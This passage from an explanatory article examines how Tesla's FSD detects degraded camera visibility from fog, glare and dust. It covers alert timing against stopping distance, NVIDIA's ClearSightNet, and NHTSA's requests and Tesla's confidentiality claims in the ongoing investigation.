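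| Alert after the cloud comes into view | Time left to the vehicle at full speed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 7 s | Stops 60 m before it |
| 3 s | 5 s | Stops just in time |
| 4 s | 4 s | Hits it at 68 km/h |
| 5 s | 3 s | Hits it at 97 km/h |
| 7 s | 1 s | Hits it at 108 km/h |

The detector recognises the dust in every row, so a test that counted only whether it eventually raised an alarm would give it a perfect score each time. A test on single frames could be almost as misleading. If the detector missed the first five seconds of a one-minute recording of driving through dust and flagged the rest, it would label 92% of the frames correctly, but on this road the driver would have hit the stationary vehicle.

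Reducing false alarms can lengthen the delay. Suppose the detector's score rises steadily from 0 to 1 over the five seconds after the cloud comes into view. With a threshold of 0.4, the alarm comes after two seconds and the car stops with 30 metres to spare. If the developers raise the threshold to 0.8 to reduce false alarms, the alarm comes after four seconds and the car crashes at 68 km/h. The detector still detects the cloud, so the number of missed events doesn't change.

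NHTSA asks what Tesla did in its updates since April 2023 to reduce false detections and unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether this changed the rates of correct and missed detections. It also requests the thresholds and the counts of correct and wrong results for two programs, the "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and the Vision Failsafe Ranker. These counts would not necessarily reveal a two-second delay, so NHTSA also needs the time intervals.

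A detector that reacts only once the camera's view is poor can be too late, even if it reacts instantly. If the stationary vehicle is 60 metres inside the cloud and the alarm comes as the car enters it, the car reaches the vehicle before the driver has started to brake. The system has to recognise the cloud before the car enters it, which is presumably why NHTSA measures the time from when the obscurity "first comes into view". Alternatively, FSD could slow down as soon as it suspects poor visibility, without waiting for the driver to react, but every false detection would then slow the car unnecessarily, perhaps with another car close behind.

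An alert also helps only if the driver notices it. According to the letter, an update in 2024 changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Tesla may have had a good reason, since drivers learn to ignore alarms that are often false, but a driver who isn't looking at the screen can easily miss a silent alert. If the alert in the example came just early enough to avoid a collision, a driver who took two seconds longer to notice it would crash at 97 km/h.

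NHTSA writes that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for intervening. An attentive driver would notice dense fog, but glare may be harder to judge from the driver's seat, because the camera sits elsewhere behind the windscreen and the sun can blind it while the driver has a sun visor down.

### A detector trained on known kinds of blindness

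The chip company NVIDIA has published a description of a comparable function. Abhishek Bajpayee, writing on the company's developer blog, presents ClearSightNet, a neural network that judges how well each camera can see. It divides the image into areas and marks two kinds of blindness:

- *Occlusion.* Mud, dust or snow covers the view, or the sun has saturated the pixels, so the area contains no information.
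- *Reduced visibility.* Heavy rain, water drops, glare or fog impairs the view, but perception may still partly work.

The network produces a mask showing the affected areas and a number for the share of the image they cover. Bajpayee suggests that a car could prevent automated driving from starting when this share is high, prompt the driver to clean the lens or windscreen, or give the camera's results less weight.

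The affected share of the image would be a poor basis for a warning on its own. In a one-megapixel camera with 1,250 pixels across a 40-degree view, a car 100 metres ahead is about 32 pixels wide and 27 high, less than 0.1% of the image. A small patch of glare can hide it completely, while mud over a tenth of the sky may not matter. The mask is more useful because the system can use it to check whether an affected area overlaps the road ahead.

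ClearSightNet differs from an OOD detector mainly in that it learns from examples of impaired views, so more foggy images should make it better at recognising fog. Adding foggy images to an OOD detector's reference set can instead make it stop flagging fog. ClearSightNet's approach is therefore a considerable advantage for common conditions like those in the Tesla crashes. The car can also use the result to choose a response, since mud requires cleaning and fog requires a lower speed.

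However, a network trained on known causes of blindness may not recognise a new one. Bajpayee's examples don't include cracked glass or colour errors, and ClearSightNet could assign a crack to whichever kind of blindness it resembles most, or treat the view as clear. An OOD detector has a better chance of flagging such an image, but it may also flag a horse-drawn carriage that the camera captures clearly. A car could use both, a network like ClearSightNet to warn the driver and an OOD detector to find kinds of blindness that the developers overlooked.

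ClearSightNet takes 0.7 to 1.3 milliseconds per frame on Xavier, an older NVIDIA car computer. At 108 km/h, a car travels about 4 centimetres in 1.3 milliseconds, so the calculation barely delays a warning. The timing of the warning depends mainly on how early the network detects a developing problem and how many frames the system waits for before it reacts. Bajpayee gives no figures for either, or for accuracy.

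### What Tesla has not made public

Tesla's degradation detection may resemble ClearSightNet. In the July letter, NHTSA asks for the size of the training sets for both Vision Failsafe programs, the number of examples with fog, glare and airborne dust, and samples of each condition that triggers the failsafe. These requests suggest that the programs use classifiers trained on known conditions. But the letter doesn't describe how the programs work, and they may be only part of the system.

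Nobody outside Tesla and NHTSA can therefore say which cues the system uses, whether it analyzes single frames or sequences, where its thresholds lie, or how often it misses poor visibility or raises a false alarm. The time intervals are not public either, and it is unclear which cars have which version.

Tesla has tried to keep much of this confidential. In December 2024, it asked NHTSA to protect marked parts of its first response permanently because they explain in detail how FSD works in reduced visibility (*Request for Confidential Treatment*, 2024). Tesla argued that competitors could use the information to improve their own technology and that "nefarious actors" could use it to smear the brand. It made similar requests for data on 22 incidents (*Request for Confidential Treatment*, 2025) and on eight incidents (*Request for Confidential Treatment*, 2026).

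Another reply has no public version because Tesla requested confidentiality for all of it, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025). That reply may not concern degradation detection, because it followed up on NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-02* (2025), which dealt with Tesla's plans for an automated driving system based on FSD. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reported that nearly all of the 55 documents on the agency's case page were fully redacted or contained Tesla's redaction requests.

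During the preliminary evaluation, Tesla submitted a confidential document titled "Radar Saves Us". Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) drew attention to it in July. NHTSA considers the document particularly relevant to changes in degradation detection and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras alone, and wants the related emails, meeting notes and test records. The title suggests that someone at Tesla saw a safety benefit in radar, but not in which situations or on what evidence.

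Tesla originally had until August 12, 2026 to answer the July letter. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline to September 23 for eight of the 24 requests, including those on photon counting, "Radar Saves Us", the individual crashes and the reduction of false alarms. The answers on time intervals, the removed chime and the detectors' error counts were still due in August.

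By December 2026, no public version of Tesla's answers had been found, nor had any recall or closing report for the engineering analysis. Tesla may have answered confidentially, as it did before. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), written after a crash on October 13, describes the analysis as ongoing.

Meanwhile, on November 21, Tesla announced the first release of FSD version 15 to a limited group of drivers. In the release notes in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), Tesla promises better speed handling in bad weather, which could leave more time for a warning. It also announces less strict driver monitoring in the faster driving profiles. If drivers respond more slowly as a result, degradation detection has to warn them 30 metres earlier for every extra second they take at 108 km/h.
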